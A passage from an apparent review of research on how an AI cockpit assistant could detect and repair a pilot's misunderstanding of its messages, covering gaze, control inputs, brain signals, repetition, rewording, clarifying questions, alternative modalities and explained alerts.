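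Gaze can reveal a misunderstanding only if different interpretations lead people to look at different things. In the RIVER case they may not, because the altitude setting is a natural place to look whether the pilot intends to descend now or later. Gaze at the map is more promising, because a pilot who searches for RIVER behind the aircraft's symbol is probably wrong about where it is.

### Comparing a pilot's actions with the expected ones

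Cockpit researchers have relied mostly on actions. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) describes two assistants that follow the flight alongside the crew. CAMA, the military one, compared pilots' behavior with a model of the rules and a model of their own habits. According to Lenz and Onken's *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)*, it was meant to keep growing amounts of information and automation from overloading the pilot.

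CAMA uses the mission's goals to distinguish an error from a changed intention, so it might accept an early descent when a storm is ahead but warn about the same descent in clear air. A pilot who had a good reason that CAMA's designers had not listed would get the same warning as one who misread the message.

Callantine's program CATS received clearances by data link, as digital messages, so it did not need speech recognition to identify the controller's instructions. It waited for later data before treating an unexpected action as an error. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when a pilot presses a mode button too soon, but an aircraft that leaves its level with traffic below is already in trouble when the confirming data arrive. TCAS checks the aircraft's vertical movement every second, without such a delay.

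These systems have come closer to real operation than most of the others in this field. Onken reports extensive simulator tests of CASSY and successful flight tests on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, with the same kind of test planned for CAMA. CATS ran on data from real flights. The flights show that a program can follow a crew's actions in a working cockpit. Without a count of correct and incorrect classifications, however, the detection rate and the number of needless warnings a crew would hear in a month of flying remain unknown.

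CAMA and CATS also lack the GIVE model's estimate of how people are likely to misread a particular message. Adding one would be a natural next step. If pilots often take "descend flight level 240 after passing RIVER" to mean "descend now", then an early descent after that message is stronger evidence of misunderstanding than the same descent after "maintain level until RIVER".

### Brain signals and missed alerts

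An operator may ignore a message without any visible sign, so some researchers have looked for signs in brain activity. In *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain's electrical activity in 24 aircrew as each flew a simulator alone and heard alerts and air traffic control messages. They trained a classifier to tell from the recordings whether a pilot had processed a sound as relevant or irrelevant to the task. They then fed its output into a cognitive model, a program that simulates how a person perceives an event and decides how to respond.

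With the brain data, the model matched individual pilots' responses to alerts and messages 87% of the time, compared with 72% for a conventional model of how pilots ought to respond.

On Clark's levels of understanding, this evidence concerns whether the pilot attended to the message and perhaps recognised that it mattered. If the RIVER message produced no such response, the assistant would have good reason to repeat all of it. But a pilot who thinks that RIVER is already behind the aircraft has also heard the message and treated it as relevant. That pilot's brain response would probably look like that of a pilot who had understood, so an assistant that took it as proof of understanding would be making the same mistake as the photocopier.

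### Assistants that watch a physical task

Smart glasses now let an assistant watch a person's hands through a camera and talk them through a job such as making coffee. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), released in November, tested how well such assistants choose when to speak. It used 115 recorded sessions in which a human instructor watched the user's view and gave spoken guidance. The researchers labelled each of the instructor's remarks with what prompted it, whether it was necessary, and the period when it would have been useful.

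For remarks that the user did not ask for, three moments matter: the first sign that help may be needed (t_early), the point where the evidence is sufficient (t_evid), and the last moment when speaking is still useful (t_latest). A correct remark at time t gets one of two scores:

Before t_evid: 1 − 0.7 × ((t_evid − t) / (t_evid − t_early))²

From t_evid on: √cos( π(t − t_evid) / 2(t_latest − t_evid) )

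In the RIVER case, the incomplete reply could count as the first sign of misunderstanding and the start of the descent as sufficient evidence. Suppose the reply comes at 0 seconds, the descent starts at 10, and a reminder is useful until 30. A reminder would then score about 0.83 at 5 seconds, 0.84 at 20 seconds and 0.40 at 28 seconds. Zhao and colleagues fitted the scoring curve to three researchers' ratings of remarks from one of the two sets of recordings. A curve for aviation would need to fall more steeply, because a ten-second delay is far more serious when an aircraft is descending toward converging traffic than when someone is making coffee.

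None of the five assistants averaged above 0.07 across the necessary remarks that users had not asked for, with each missed remark scored as zero. The human instructors scored 0.92 on one set of recordings and 0.88 on the other. The comparison favours the humans because their own remarks supplied the list of correct ones, but this can't explain so large a gap. Correcting users' errors and helping users who were stuck were among the assistants' weakest areas.

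False alarms were just as common as misses. Fewer than 17% of the remarks by Zhao and colleagues' own assistant matched a remark by the instructor at a suitable time. Some of the rest may have been harmless or helpful, since an instructor's silence does not prove that speaking would have been wrong. The assistant answered users' questions with a median delay of about 1.2 seconds, so slow processing was not the main problem.

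A comparison on one set of recordings shows what happens when an assistant speaks more freely. The second version used the same perception and memory but let a language model decide directly whether to make an unprompted remark:

| | Selective version | Freer version |
|---|---|---|
| Score for necessary unprompted remarks | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Unprompted remarks that were correct and timely | 7% | 2% |
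| Unprompted remarks per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Share of the user's speaking time talked over | 21% | 75% |

The freer version missed less, but only by talking almost without pause.

Zhao and colleagues then told two of the systems when to speak. On unprompted remarks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.259, up from 0.063, and 0.354 when they also supplied the facts that called for the remark. Recognising the right moment is evidently a large part of the difficulty. But even when given both the moment and the facts, the system usually failed to produce the needed remark.

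How much help people need also depends on what they already know. In the recordings, a remark was necessary for 13% of completed steps when users had seen the recipe beforehand, and for 66% when they relied on the instructor for every step. Pilots resemble the first group, so an assistant tuned on novices would interrupt them far too often. Caetano, Aponte and Sra (2024), in *An Interaction Design Toolkit for Physical Task Guidance*, also ask whether an assistant should mention every mistake it detects, since some mistakes do less harm than the interruption would.

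An error in these recordings is not necessarily a misunderstanding. The user may have misread an instruction, forgotten it, never received one, or accidentally spilled the coffee. The test also used fixed recordings, so users could not respond to an assistant, and the scores do not show whether a remark would have corrected the error.

### Faces and voices after a robot's mistake

People frown, pause or turn their heads when a machine does something odd. The ERR@HRI contests invited teams to detect such moments automatically. The 2024 contest used recordings of people talking with a robot coach, labelled for the robot's mistakes, the person's awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. The 2025 contest supplied data on faces, speech and head movements from 16 hours of conversation with robots that ran on language models. Its labels marked the robot's errors and the moments when the person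 seemed to want to correct the robot. The organisers judged entries partly on their false alarms.

In these recordings the machine is at fault, often because it has misunderstood the person, and the person reacts because they know something is wrong. Pilots who have confidently misunderstood a message have no reason to react this way. They show surprise later, if at all, when the assistant says something that doesn't fit or another aircraft appears where they don't expect one. As a first warning of misunderstanding, a reaction detector is therefore likely to miss the cases that matter most. It might still be useful for detecting non-understanding, which people notice, or for checking how they respond to a repair.

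### Choosing among the signals

| Signal | When it appears | What else can produce it | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Before the action | Searching or routine scanning | Real objects on a table |
| Movements and controls | As the action begins | Slips, disagreement, a newer instruction | Research aircraft in flight |
| Brain response to an alert | Soon after the alert | A correct understanding | Simulated flights |
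| Face, voice and head | After a surprise | A mistake by the machine | Recorded talks with robots |
| Camera view of the task | As a mistake unfolds | Slips, forgetting, a different method | Recordings of guided tasks |

None of the signals is specific to misunderstanding, and the earliest are not the most specific. In GIVE, gaze provided more than a second's extra warning, but searching could be mistaken for choosing. A control movement comes later but shows that the person has committed to something. A system can use both signals and respond differently to each. The RIVER assistant might highlight the restriction on the map when the operator's gaze suggests a misunderstanding, and speak only after an early change on the autopilot panel.

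As with readback checkers, a larger share of alerts will be false in operation than in the laboratory, because misunderstandings are rarer. The GIVE programs had recorded the intended button in 848 of the longer test episodes, so players apparently pressed the wrong one in about 15% of them. At that rate, if a detector found 80% of misunderstandings and wrongly flagged 10% of the other cases, 59% of its alerts would be correct. If pilots misunderstood 2% of messages, only 14% would be correct.

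Some results may not transfer to human operators at all. In *Yes, this Way!* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2023), corrections based on a follower's movements raised the success rate from 73% to 94% in one set of tests, but the follower was a program trained to use those corrections. People can ignore or misunderstand them.

Some signals are also harder to collect in a cockpit than others. Eye trackers lose calibration, and few airline crews would accept wearing electrodes for a whole shift to record brain activity. Modern aircraft already provide data on control inputs and the aircraft's movement, and the assistant has its own record of the message. These are the obvious signals for the RIVER assistant to start with. A trial that included pilots who sometimes misunderstood, and reported misses and false alarms for these signals, would fill the largest gap in the cockpit research.

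## Experiments on repeating, rewording and asking

Once the RIVER assistant has good evidence that the pilot has misread its message, it can repeat the message, stress part of it, reword it or ask a question. Most of these remedies are on EASA's list. Researchers have tested versions of all four, but in several of the main experiments a machine had failed to understand a person. Those results help explain why a remedy works or fails, but they don't show how often it would work on a pilot.

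### Repeating the message

Repetition gives the listener another chance to hear the words, so it works best when the trouble was brief. If noise that comes and goes at random covers "after passing RIVER" in one message out of ten, a message and its repetition will both lose those words only once in a hundred times. If the pilot heard every word but misunderstood them, repetition is likely to fail too, because the cause of the misunderstanding is still there.

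Skantze's *Exploring non-understanding recovery* describes an exchange in which repetition failed. One person guided another around a simulated campus, but the guide couldn't hear the walker and could only read a speech recogniser's transcript. When a walker said "that's right", the transcript read "west with". The guide asked for a repeat, the walker said "that's right" again, and the transcript read "that there with". Repeating the phrase could not help because the recogniser's language model did not cover it.

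Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, measured how much the cause matters. They had 46 people book conference rooms by telephone with an automated system called RoomLine. Whenever RoomLine got no usable meaning from a caller, it tried one of ten strategies. For one group of callers it chose the strategy at random, and Bohus and Rudnicky counted how often it correctly understood the caller's next turn:

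| What the system did | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Dropped the question and asked or offered something else | 64.4% |
| Explained the state of the booking and gave sample answers | 58.5% |
| Gave sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeated its own question | 49.2% |
| Explained its question and gave sample answers | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question in a longer form | 37.7% |
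| Said that it might not have understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Each figure is based on only 46 to 90 uses, so small differences are unreliable, but asking for a repeat was clearly among the weakest strategies.

For the other group, a person who could hear the caller chose the strategy within a second or two. Asking for a repeat then worked 53.0% of the time, and it was the only strategy that improved by a statistically significant amount. Asking for a repeat makes sense when a noise such as a slammed door caused the problem, but not when the system has no grammar for the request. The software could not make this distinction. A model that Bohus and Rudnicky trained on the data available to RoomLine predicted the success of a request to repeat no better than a rule that always predicted failure.

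Better choices of strategy helped most when callers were having trouble. Non-native speakers completed 57.4% of their tasks when a person chose the strategies and 31.6% when the system chose at random, although only 12 participants were non-native speakers. Native speakers completed 85.2% in both groups.

The RIVER assistant has an advantage over RoomLine here because it can check what else was making noise when it spoke. If a chime or a radio call overlapped with "after passing RIVER", it has good reason to repeat those words. If the cockpit was quiet, another cause is more likely, so it should change the message.

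Repetition is less useful in text. Steindl, Schäfer and Ludwig (2024), in *CoPrUS*, point out that chat users can still see the earlier message, so sending it again adds nothing. They recommend rephrasing it, explaining particular words or adding context.

### Stressing the misread words

If the assistant can tell which words the pilot misread, it can repeat the message with the stress on those words. *Generating Contrastive Referring Expressions* (Villalba, Teichmann and Koller, 2017) presents a method for choosing which words to stress, designed partly for the GIVE treasure hunt, where the person misunderstands the machine.

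The method assumes that the player misheard the description of a button as a different description and then followed that one correctly. Many descriptions could fit the button the player chose, so the program looks for the one that differs least from the original. It counts each word inserted, deleted or replaced as one edit. If r is the original description, s is a series of edits that would turn it into a description of the chosen button, and C is the cost of an edit, then:

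P(s | r) ∝ exp(−C × number of edits in s)

The most probable series is therefore the shortest. Suppose the program says "the blue button below the window" and the player heads for a yellow button above the window. Two replacements turn the program's phrase into the nearest description of that button, "the yellow button above the window". The program then stresses the two original words that differ: "No, the BLUE button BELOW the window."

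The same method can produce corrections for the RIVER message. MAPLE is an invented point further along the route:

| What the pilot does | Nearest message that fits | Edits | Words to stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets 220 and waits for RIVER | "Descend flight level 220 after passing RIVER" | 1 | "240" |
| Passes RIVER and waits for MAPLE | "Descend flight level 240 after passing MAPLE" | 1 | "RIVER" |
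| Starts down at once | "Descend flight level 240" | 3 | "after passing RIVER" |

The method fails when a pilot thinks that RIVER is already behind the aircraft. That pilot also starts down at once, so the assistant would again stress "after passing RIVER". But the pilot heard those words correctly and thinks they are already doing what the words say, so stressing them cannot correct the pilot's mistake about where the aircraft is. Villalba and colleagues acknowledge that people also misunderstand because they weren't paying attention or because their picture of the world differs from the system's.

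To test the method, Villalba and colleagues showed people a description and the wrong object that an imaginary player had chosen, then asked which of two corrections was better. In the first experiment, 142 people made 943 choices about buttons in GIVE. In the second, 65 people made 240 choices about photographs of men. The corrections were written, with capitals in place of vocal stress. Converted from the published scores, the results were:

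| Preference | Buttons | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stress on the misread words over plain repetition | 79% | 79% |
| Stress on the misread words over stress on other words | 80% | 71% |
| Stress on other words over plain repetition | 48% | 71% |
| Stress on the misread words over a shortened version | 69% | Not tested |

People clearly noticed whether the stress was in the right place. But with the photographs, most also preferred stress on the wrong words to no stress at all. Villalba and colleagues suggest that this is because any stress at least acknowledges the misunderstanding. Misplaced stress could do harm in a cockpit. A pilot who is already descending before RIVER and hears "descend flight level TWO FOUR ZERO after passing RIVER" will check the level, find it correct and keep descending.

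The shortened version did poorly, which counts against the advice to keep repairs brief. It kept only the part of the description that contained the error, such as "the BLUE button". As one explanation, Villalba and colleagues suggest that listeners match a short correction against everything in view instead of connecting it with the original description, and there may be two blue buttons. "After RIVER" carries a similar risk if the pilot also has to change speed at another point. "Descend after RIVER" avoids the ambiguity with one more word.

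The participants in these experiments were onlookers with plenty of time, and none had to act on a correction. Their choices show which correction people prefer when reading, but a pilot might still do better with the shorter one.

### Rewording the message

A reworded correction can avoid whatever caused the misunderstanding. In another example from Villalba and colleagues, a listener has picked the wrong cup after hearing "the yellow cup to the right of the jar". The speaker could say "No, not that one", which rules out that cup but doesn't help the listener find the right one. Repeating the description, with or without stress, relies on the same words as before. "No, the mug with squares" describes the cup differently, so it can work even if the listener disagrees about which cup is yellow.

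For the RIVER message, the new description could be a distance. "Not yet. RIVER is twelve miles ahead" contrasts the intended time with the one the pilot seems to have chosen and corrects the false belief about where RIVER is. It also gives a pilot who simply overlooked the condition what they need, so the assistant doesn't have to know which mistake the pilot made. At 150 words a minute, the seven-word correction takes about three seconds to say, and an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses roughly 90 feet in that time. "Not yet" should come first because the pilot can act on it before hearing the rest.

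Rewording can fail if the pilot mistakes the new wording for a new instruction. The photocopier users in Suchman's study treated each changed display as a response to their last action. Similarly, a pilot might hear "maintain your level for twelve miles" as a new clearance that cancels the descent. Keeping the name RIVER helps the pilot connect the correction with the original message.

Language models can easily produce such rewordings. Steindl and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.1 to add communication problems and repairs to nearly 1,900 written dialogues about bookings and similar tasks. In some dialogues, the user misunderstands the system, carries on, later realises the mistake and asks about it, and the system clarifies what it meant. A second language model graded each added line from 1 to 5, and the program kept the first version that scored at least 4, or the best of ten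 attempts if none did.

Steindl and colleagues intended the dialogues as more realistic material for training and testing. A language model wrote both the users' mistakes and the repairs, so the dialogues can't show whether the repairs would work on real people. The invented users also always start the repair themselves. A system trained on these examples might learn to answer "Did you mean after RIVER?", but it wouldn't practice noticing that a pilot who asked nothing had started descending too early.

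### Asking a question

Skantze's campus experiment shows how people respond when they can't understand somebody. Eight pairs held 40 conversations in which a guide gave directions to a walker and read the walker's replies on a screen, as transcribed by a speech recogniser. The recogniser got about 42% of the walkers' words wrong. The guides rarely acted on its errors, but they often got nothing usable from the screen. When that happened, they were about equally likely to say they hadn't understood or ask again, to give the next direction anyway, or to ask about the walker's surroundings, with questions such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?"

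Only the questions about surroundings led to a significantly better understanding of the walker's next remark. The median answer to these questions had eight words, compared with four after the guide had signalled a failure to understand, so the improvement did not come from shorter answers. Skantze suggests that the questions kept the answers to subjects and phrases the recogniser could handle, and helped the guide make sense of a bad transcript.

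Here a person standing in for the machine failed to understand the user. An assistant that has to recognise a pilot's speech could benefit in the same way from asking about the situation, but such a question also helps when the pilot has misunderstood the assistant. "How far do you have to RIVER?" reveals where the pilot thinks RIVER is without suggesting an answer, and a pilot who has understood can answer it without feeling corrected.

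RoomLine's best strategy was also to move on, but people seem to do this less when the exact words matter. Skantze cites experiments by Schlangen and Fernández in which the same amount of noise led to many more clarification requests when one person was dictating to another than when the pair were solving a problem. Passing on a level restriction is closer to dictation, so the assistant can change the question but can't leave the restriction unresolved.

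Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Resilient Chatbots*, asked people which repairs they liked. Their 203 online participants made 1,624 choices between pairs of scripted chats in which a chatbot had misunderstood a user. In one, the user wants to add a daughter to a credit card and the chatbot takes this as a request to add a new card. The chatbot then used one of eight strategies:

- acting on its best guess;
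- repeating its opening prompt;
- asking the user to confirm its guess;
- offering a list of possible meanings;
- passing the user to a human agent;
- highlighting the words in the user's message that had led to its guess;
- naming those words in a question that asked the user to confirm the guess;
- pointing out the words it did not know.

Participants preferred the list of options to each of the other seven strategies. Pointing out unknown words came second. Passing the user to a human agent came last when the scripted repair succeeded, but second when it failed.

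Ashktorab and colleagues measured which repair strategies people preferred, but they decided in advance whether each scripted repair would succeed, so the study could not show which strategy repairs the most misunderstandings. They also note that a real list of options may not contain the right one, and some participants valued being able to choose "none of the above". An assistant that asks "Now or at RIVER?" should likewise be ready for a pilot who answers "Neither, we've been recleared."

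The studies differ on whether a machine should admit that something has gone wrong. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people generally disliked a chatbot that carried on regardless. But Skantze's walkers felt less successful the more often their guide signalled a failure to understand, while the actual number of failures had no measurable effect. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the chat records of 36 students and found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use the following week. None of these measures shows whether the person understood better. An apology takes time, so in the RIVER case the assistant should leave it out or save it for later.

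The kinds of question the assistant could ask differ more in the evidence they yield than in the time they take. The word counts below come from the sample exchanges, not from an experiment:

| Question and answer | Words | What a correct answer shows | Misreading it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Descending after RIVER?" "Affirm." | 4 | The pilot agrees with the statement | The pilot agrees from habit, or thinks RIVER is behind |
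| "Now or at RIVER?" "At RIVER." | 6 | The pilot can pick the right plan | The pilot's own reading is not among the options |
| "Read back the restriction." "After passing RIVER." | 7 | The pilot has the right words | The pilot thinks RIVER is behind |
| "Where will you start down?" "At RIVER, twelve miles." | 9 | The pilot has the right plan and position | The pilot names the right place by luck |

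At 150 words a minute, the open question in the last row takes about two seconds longer than the yes-or-no check, plus any extra time the pilot needs to think. Its answer is also harder for a speech recogniser to handle.

Those seconds can yield much better evidence. In the earlier illustration, a reply that left out RIVER implied a 12.5% chance that the pilot had misunderstood. Suppose that pilots who have understood always answer correctly, and that half of those who have misunderstood would still say "affirm". An "affirm" then lowers the chance of a misunderstanding only to about 7%. If just one in twenty of the pilots who have misunderstood would name the right place by chance, a correct answer to the open question lowers it from 12.5% to 0.7%. The open question is therefore better before the descent begins, when there is time for a full answer. The yes-or-no check, however, mentions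 RIVER and so reminds a pilot who had overlooked it.

### A robot that adapts as it speaks

An assistant could also look for signs of understanding while it is still explaining. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Do You Follow?*, built a robot that does this when it describes a painting. As in the RIVER case, the person might fail to understand the machine. The robot uses the listener's speech and head movements to classify their reaction as positive, negative or neutral.

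When the listener reacts negatively, for example by shaking their head, the robot speaks more slowly and presents fewer facts at a time. It also becomes less likely to rely on the facts that caused trouble. In one example, the listener shakes their head after the robot says that "the commander of the French Army" died of malaria, and the robot then explains that the commander was the Duke of Anjou. It is clarifying a description that its last sentence depended on, much as the assistant does when it tells the pilot where RIVER is.

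If the listener doesn't react, the robot looks at them and asks something like "Did you get that?" If the listener still gives no clear answer, the robot counts the reaction as negative.

Each of 43 people heard the adaptive robot describe one painting and a fixed version describe another. The fixed version treated every reaction as positive. Sixty percent of the listeners preferred the adaptive version, and 37% preferred the fixed one. They also rated the adaptive version as more flexible and more humanlike, but not as more competent. They knew beforehand which version would adapt to them, which may have influenced these ratings.

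After the adaptive presentation, listeners correctly answered more of the general questions, such as those about the title and the artist, but fewer of the questions about details. Axelsson and Skantze suggest that the adaptive robot kept restating basic facts while it introduced new ones. It may also have presented too many details at once when listeners seemed to be following. In a test of an earlier version, Axelsson and Skantze (2019) found that the adaptive robot engaged listeners more but did not improve their recall.

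Several people said that the adaptive version of the robot made them feel stressed, even though it asked for a reaction less than twice on average in a presentation of up to four minutes. One said that the robot's checks made him forget what it had just told him. A pilot who has to remember a level and a condition could forget one of them in the same way, so the assistant should keep such checks for messages where a mistake would matter.

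Asking "Did you get that?" is also a poor way to detect misunderstanding. A listener who has confidently misunderstood a fact will nod, and the robot will then treat the fact as understood and may rely on it in later sentences.

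## Experiments on changing modality and adding reasons

Repeating, rewording and asking all rely on speech, which may be the channel that just failed. An assistant can instead move its message to another modality, such as a display or a vibration, or explain the reason for the message. Most experiments on these two remedies measure whether people noticed or followed a message, which doesn't show how they interpreted it.

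### What another channel adds and costs

Suppose the pilot is listening to a controller when the aircraft starts down before RIVER. If the assistant spoke, its voice would compete with the controller's, but a highlight on the map would not. A line of text also stays available after it is delivered, unlike speech. And a map can show a spatial relation that words leave out. The phrase "after passing RIVER" doesn't tell the pilot where RIVER is, but the map shows it twelve miles ahead of the aircraft symbol, which is what a pilot who thinks RIVER is already behind needs to know.

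The permanence of text may also delay a response. *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, by Sarter, reviews work by Latorella in which people were slower to start an interrupting task when it arrived visually, and also when they were busy with a listening task. Sarter explains that people put off a visual message because it will still be there later. The text "FL240 AFTER RIVER" may therefore wait longest when the pilot is on the radio. Latorella's participants were also slower when the interruption and the ongoing task used different senses, which counts against the idea that a free channel is always best.

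People also detect a signal faster when it comes in the modality they expect, so pilots who are used to hearing urgent alerts may be slow to respond to one they feel.

Using several channels at once can also cause problems. Cun and colleagues (2025) describe the benefits of combined alarms as debated, because these alarms can speed up responses but may also take longer to process, and people have difficulty with signals that disagree or arrive at different times. In the RIVER case, the autopilot panel may show 240 as the selected level while the assistant says "not yet". Both are right, because 240 is the level for later, but a pilot in a hurry could read the panel as permission.

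### Signals that pilots notice

Autopilots sometimes change mode without a command from the pilot, and often the only sign is a few letters on an instrument. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes how Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a small vibrating device worn on the wrist. They divided 21 flight instructors into three groups, which flew a simulator with the visual signal, the vibration or both. Pilots with only the visual signal noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. Pilots usually responded to the vibration about one second sooner, and in one case after two seconds instead of five. But they sometimes missed it when that arm was busy with the controls.

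These pilots had missed a signal rather than misunderstood one, so vibration remedies a failure of attention, the first of Clark's levels. Sklar and Sarter also tested a small part of understanding by signalling one kind of mode change on the inner wrist and another on the outer wrist. According to Sarter, pilots misidentified 7 of the 168 changes, or 4%. In a companion experiment with coloured signals at the edge of vision, pilots misidentified one of 576 but missed many more altogether. Pilots noticed the vibration more reliably, though they were perhaps slightly worse at identifying the change it signalled.

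A buzz with two possible meanings cannot convey "after RIVER", so if a pilot heard the message but misunderstood it, the assistant would have to follow the buzz with words or a picture.

*Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011) combined 29 studies to compare sound with vision when a second task interrupts people controlling a simulated vehicle. People did better on the interrupting task when it came as sound, but their control of the vehicle generally did not improve. They did slightly worse on a visual interruption when it was away from what they were already watching, because they had to look elsewhere. Using sound and vision together helped with alerting, locating things and communicating verbal information accurately. Finding RIVER on a map is a location task, so this supports speaking the correction and showing the waypoint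 at the same time.

*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) compared five notification designs for controllers' screens. Movement attracted attention better than colour, even animated colour, and people sometimes missed notifications. Two of the designs interfered with the main task, but a simple animated box did not. A moving outline around RIVER is therefore a better choice than turning it yellow, the kind of change that controllers at Haneda failed to notice.

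### Removing the display a pilot is watching

A pilot can hold to a mistaken plan even when the right information is already on the display. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron describe a simulator pilot who was convinced that the refuelling area was at waypoint 5, although the cockpit map showed it at waypoint 6. When the fuel level did not rise, he decided that he had missed the waypoint and flew back to it repeatedly until he ran out of fuel. His mistake resembles that of a pilot who is wrong about where RIVER is.

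Dehais and colleagues reasoned that a pilot in this state ignores more alarms, so they tried removing information instead. In December 2002 they had pilots fly to Francazal airport, near Toulouse, where simulated fog made landing dangerous. The safe choice was to return to Blagnac, where the pilots had taken off.

Seven pilots flew without help, and none turned back. Four crashed, and three landed when the runway happened to appear between fog banks. For another twelve, a person at a separate computer briefly replaced the navigation instrument the pilot was watching with short messages such as "Landing is dangerous". The central display then showed "Low visibility on Francazal, fly back to Blagnac". Nine of the twelve turned back. Two of the others said they had carried on deliberately to test the simulator. The third, who had already circled the airport five times, said he had not noticed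 the messages.

The difference is large, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. Every pilot who got help received a blanked instrument, a warning, a reason and an alternative, so their effects can't be separated. The groups may also have differed beforehand. Five of the seven unaided flights ended after one circuit of the airport, while every pilot in the other group had flown at least two before the help came.

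These pilots had misunderstood their situation rather than a machine's message. However, pilots did misunderstand the first version of the message, "Don't land", which they ignored because they took it for a fault in the simulator. They understood "Fly back to Blagnac" and "Immediate overshoot" at once. As with the change to "Level off" in TCAS, the better wording stated the action to take.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested the idea on 23 people who were controlling a real ground robot through its camera. While each participant was trying to read the writing on a target, a low-battery signal made the robot start back to base by itself. The screen showed this in three ways. For 11 of the participants, the system also removed the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then restored the video with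 the explanation over it for three more.

| | Standard alerts (12 people) | Video removed and reason shown (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the battery failure | 4 | 11 |
| Let the robot return | 4 | 10 |
| Time spent looking at the video after the failure | 91% | 60% |
| Rise in heart rate over resting level | 11.5 beats a minute | 1.6 beats a minute |

The eye-tracking data suggest that the blank screen itself had an effect. Nine of the 11 looked elsewhere in the second before the explanation appeared, five of them at the battery gauge. But everyone had learned in training what a low battery meant and how to respond, so the explanation only had to remind them.

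Dehais and colleagues also asked participants afterwards whether they had understood the robot's behaviour. All 11 who saw the explanation said yes, including the one who kept control of the robot because he believed that enough power remained. He had understood the message and disagreed with it, so measuring only compliance would have misclassified his case as a failure of communication.

Removing information can be dangerous, so Dehais and colleagues reserve the method for serious hazards where ordinary alerts have failed. The RIVER assistant should not blank the altitude display of an aircraft that is changing level.

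### A flash that half the controllers misread

In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tried a milder version that hides nothing. Whenever two aircraft came too close, a transparent orange-red layer covered the controller's whole screen for 0.3 seconds, in addition to the usual blinking label. Twenty-two experienced controllers, who had not been told about the flash, each worked through two busy 15-minute scenarios, one with the flash and one without. Each scenario contained six alerts.

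Detection rose from 57.9% to 69.4%, and the average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds, with no significant effect on the task of guiding aircraft. Interviews afterwards showed that half of the controllers had worked out what the flash was for. The other half had seen it but thought that the software or the screen was failing, or that the researchers were trying to distract them. With the flash, the first group detected 91.7% of the alerts, while the second group detected 47.0%, no better than without it.

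In this study, operators clearly misunderstood a machine's signal, as the researchers confirmed by asking them. Even a signal that is impossible to miss can be useless to someone who doesn't know what it means. Some of the gap may exist because detecting alerts helped controllers understand the flash, since a controller who spotted an alert just after a flash had the best clue to its purpose. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers would need training. Pilots would also need training for any highlight or vibration in a cockpit.

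### Showing the basis of an alert

A display can also give the reason for an alert by drawing the rule that triggers it. In *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, Pritchett and Hansman (1997) had 12 people watch a traffic display during simulated approaches to parallel runways and react when the neighbouring aircraft seemed to be turning towards them. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience and three had none.

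The experiment used two alerting rules. The first based the alarm on whether the other aircraft had entered a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. It was easy to understand but performed less well than the second, a prototype from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose alert boundary changed shape with every update. The display showed the first rule, the second or neither, and so did the alerts that participants received. Each participant completed four traffic situations for each of the nine combinations, for a total of 36 runs.

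Even without alerts, people reacted closer to when the displayed rule would have triggered one, apparently because they used the drawing to judge the traffic. When alerts followed the simpler rule, drawing either rule brought people's reactions closer to the alerts. This was true even of the MIT rule, which those alerts did not use. So people can agree more with alerts even when the display shows the wrong reason for them. For alerts based on the better rule, the benefit of a matching display was not statistically significant.

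Pritchett and Vándor (2001), in *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts*, returned to the same task in a flight simulator. They compared displays that clearly explained the basis of the alerts with displays that suggested a different basis. The match between display and alert affected how well participants detected collisions and how far they agreed with the alerts. Neither outcome tests whether participants could have explained why an alert sounded.

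Pilots' difficulties with TCAS show why the basis of an alert may need explaining. Cleveland (2013), in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display*, notes that the cockpit display emphasises how near other aircraft are, while TCAS also calculates how soon they will be closest. Its thresholds also change with altitude, with no indication to the pilot. One pilot understood a command but could not see the reason for it, complaining that it meant "Descending into an airplane that is clearly descending".

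Cleveland designed displays showing boundary lines for the alert thresholds, lines that varied with the estimated time to closest approach, and a safe target altitude. Experts reviewed them and identified situations that could still confuse a pilot, but there was no controlled trial. TCAS can also misjudge the direction of another aircraft by as much as 15 degrees, so drawing the reason for an alert as a sharp line on a map could make a rough estimate look exact.

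### "How" and "why" messages in a car

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested announcing an action separately from giving the reason for it. Sixty-four students drove a simulator that braked by itself before obstacles. About a second before braking, the car said "Car is braking" (how), "Obstacle ahead" (why), "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" (both), or nothing.

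Drivers who heard only the "how" message drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times. Those who heard both "how" and "why" drove best, with an average of 1.06 times, but felt the most negative about the experience. Without the "how" message, adding "why" made no difference to driving. Drivers who received a reason rated the car higher on a scale covering how intelligent, helpful and reliable it seemed.

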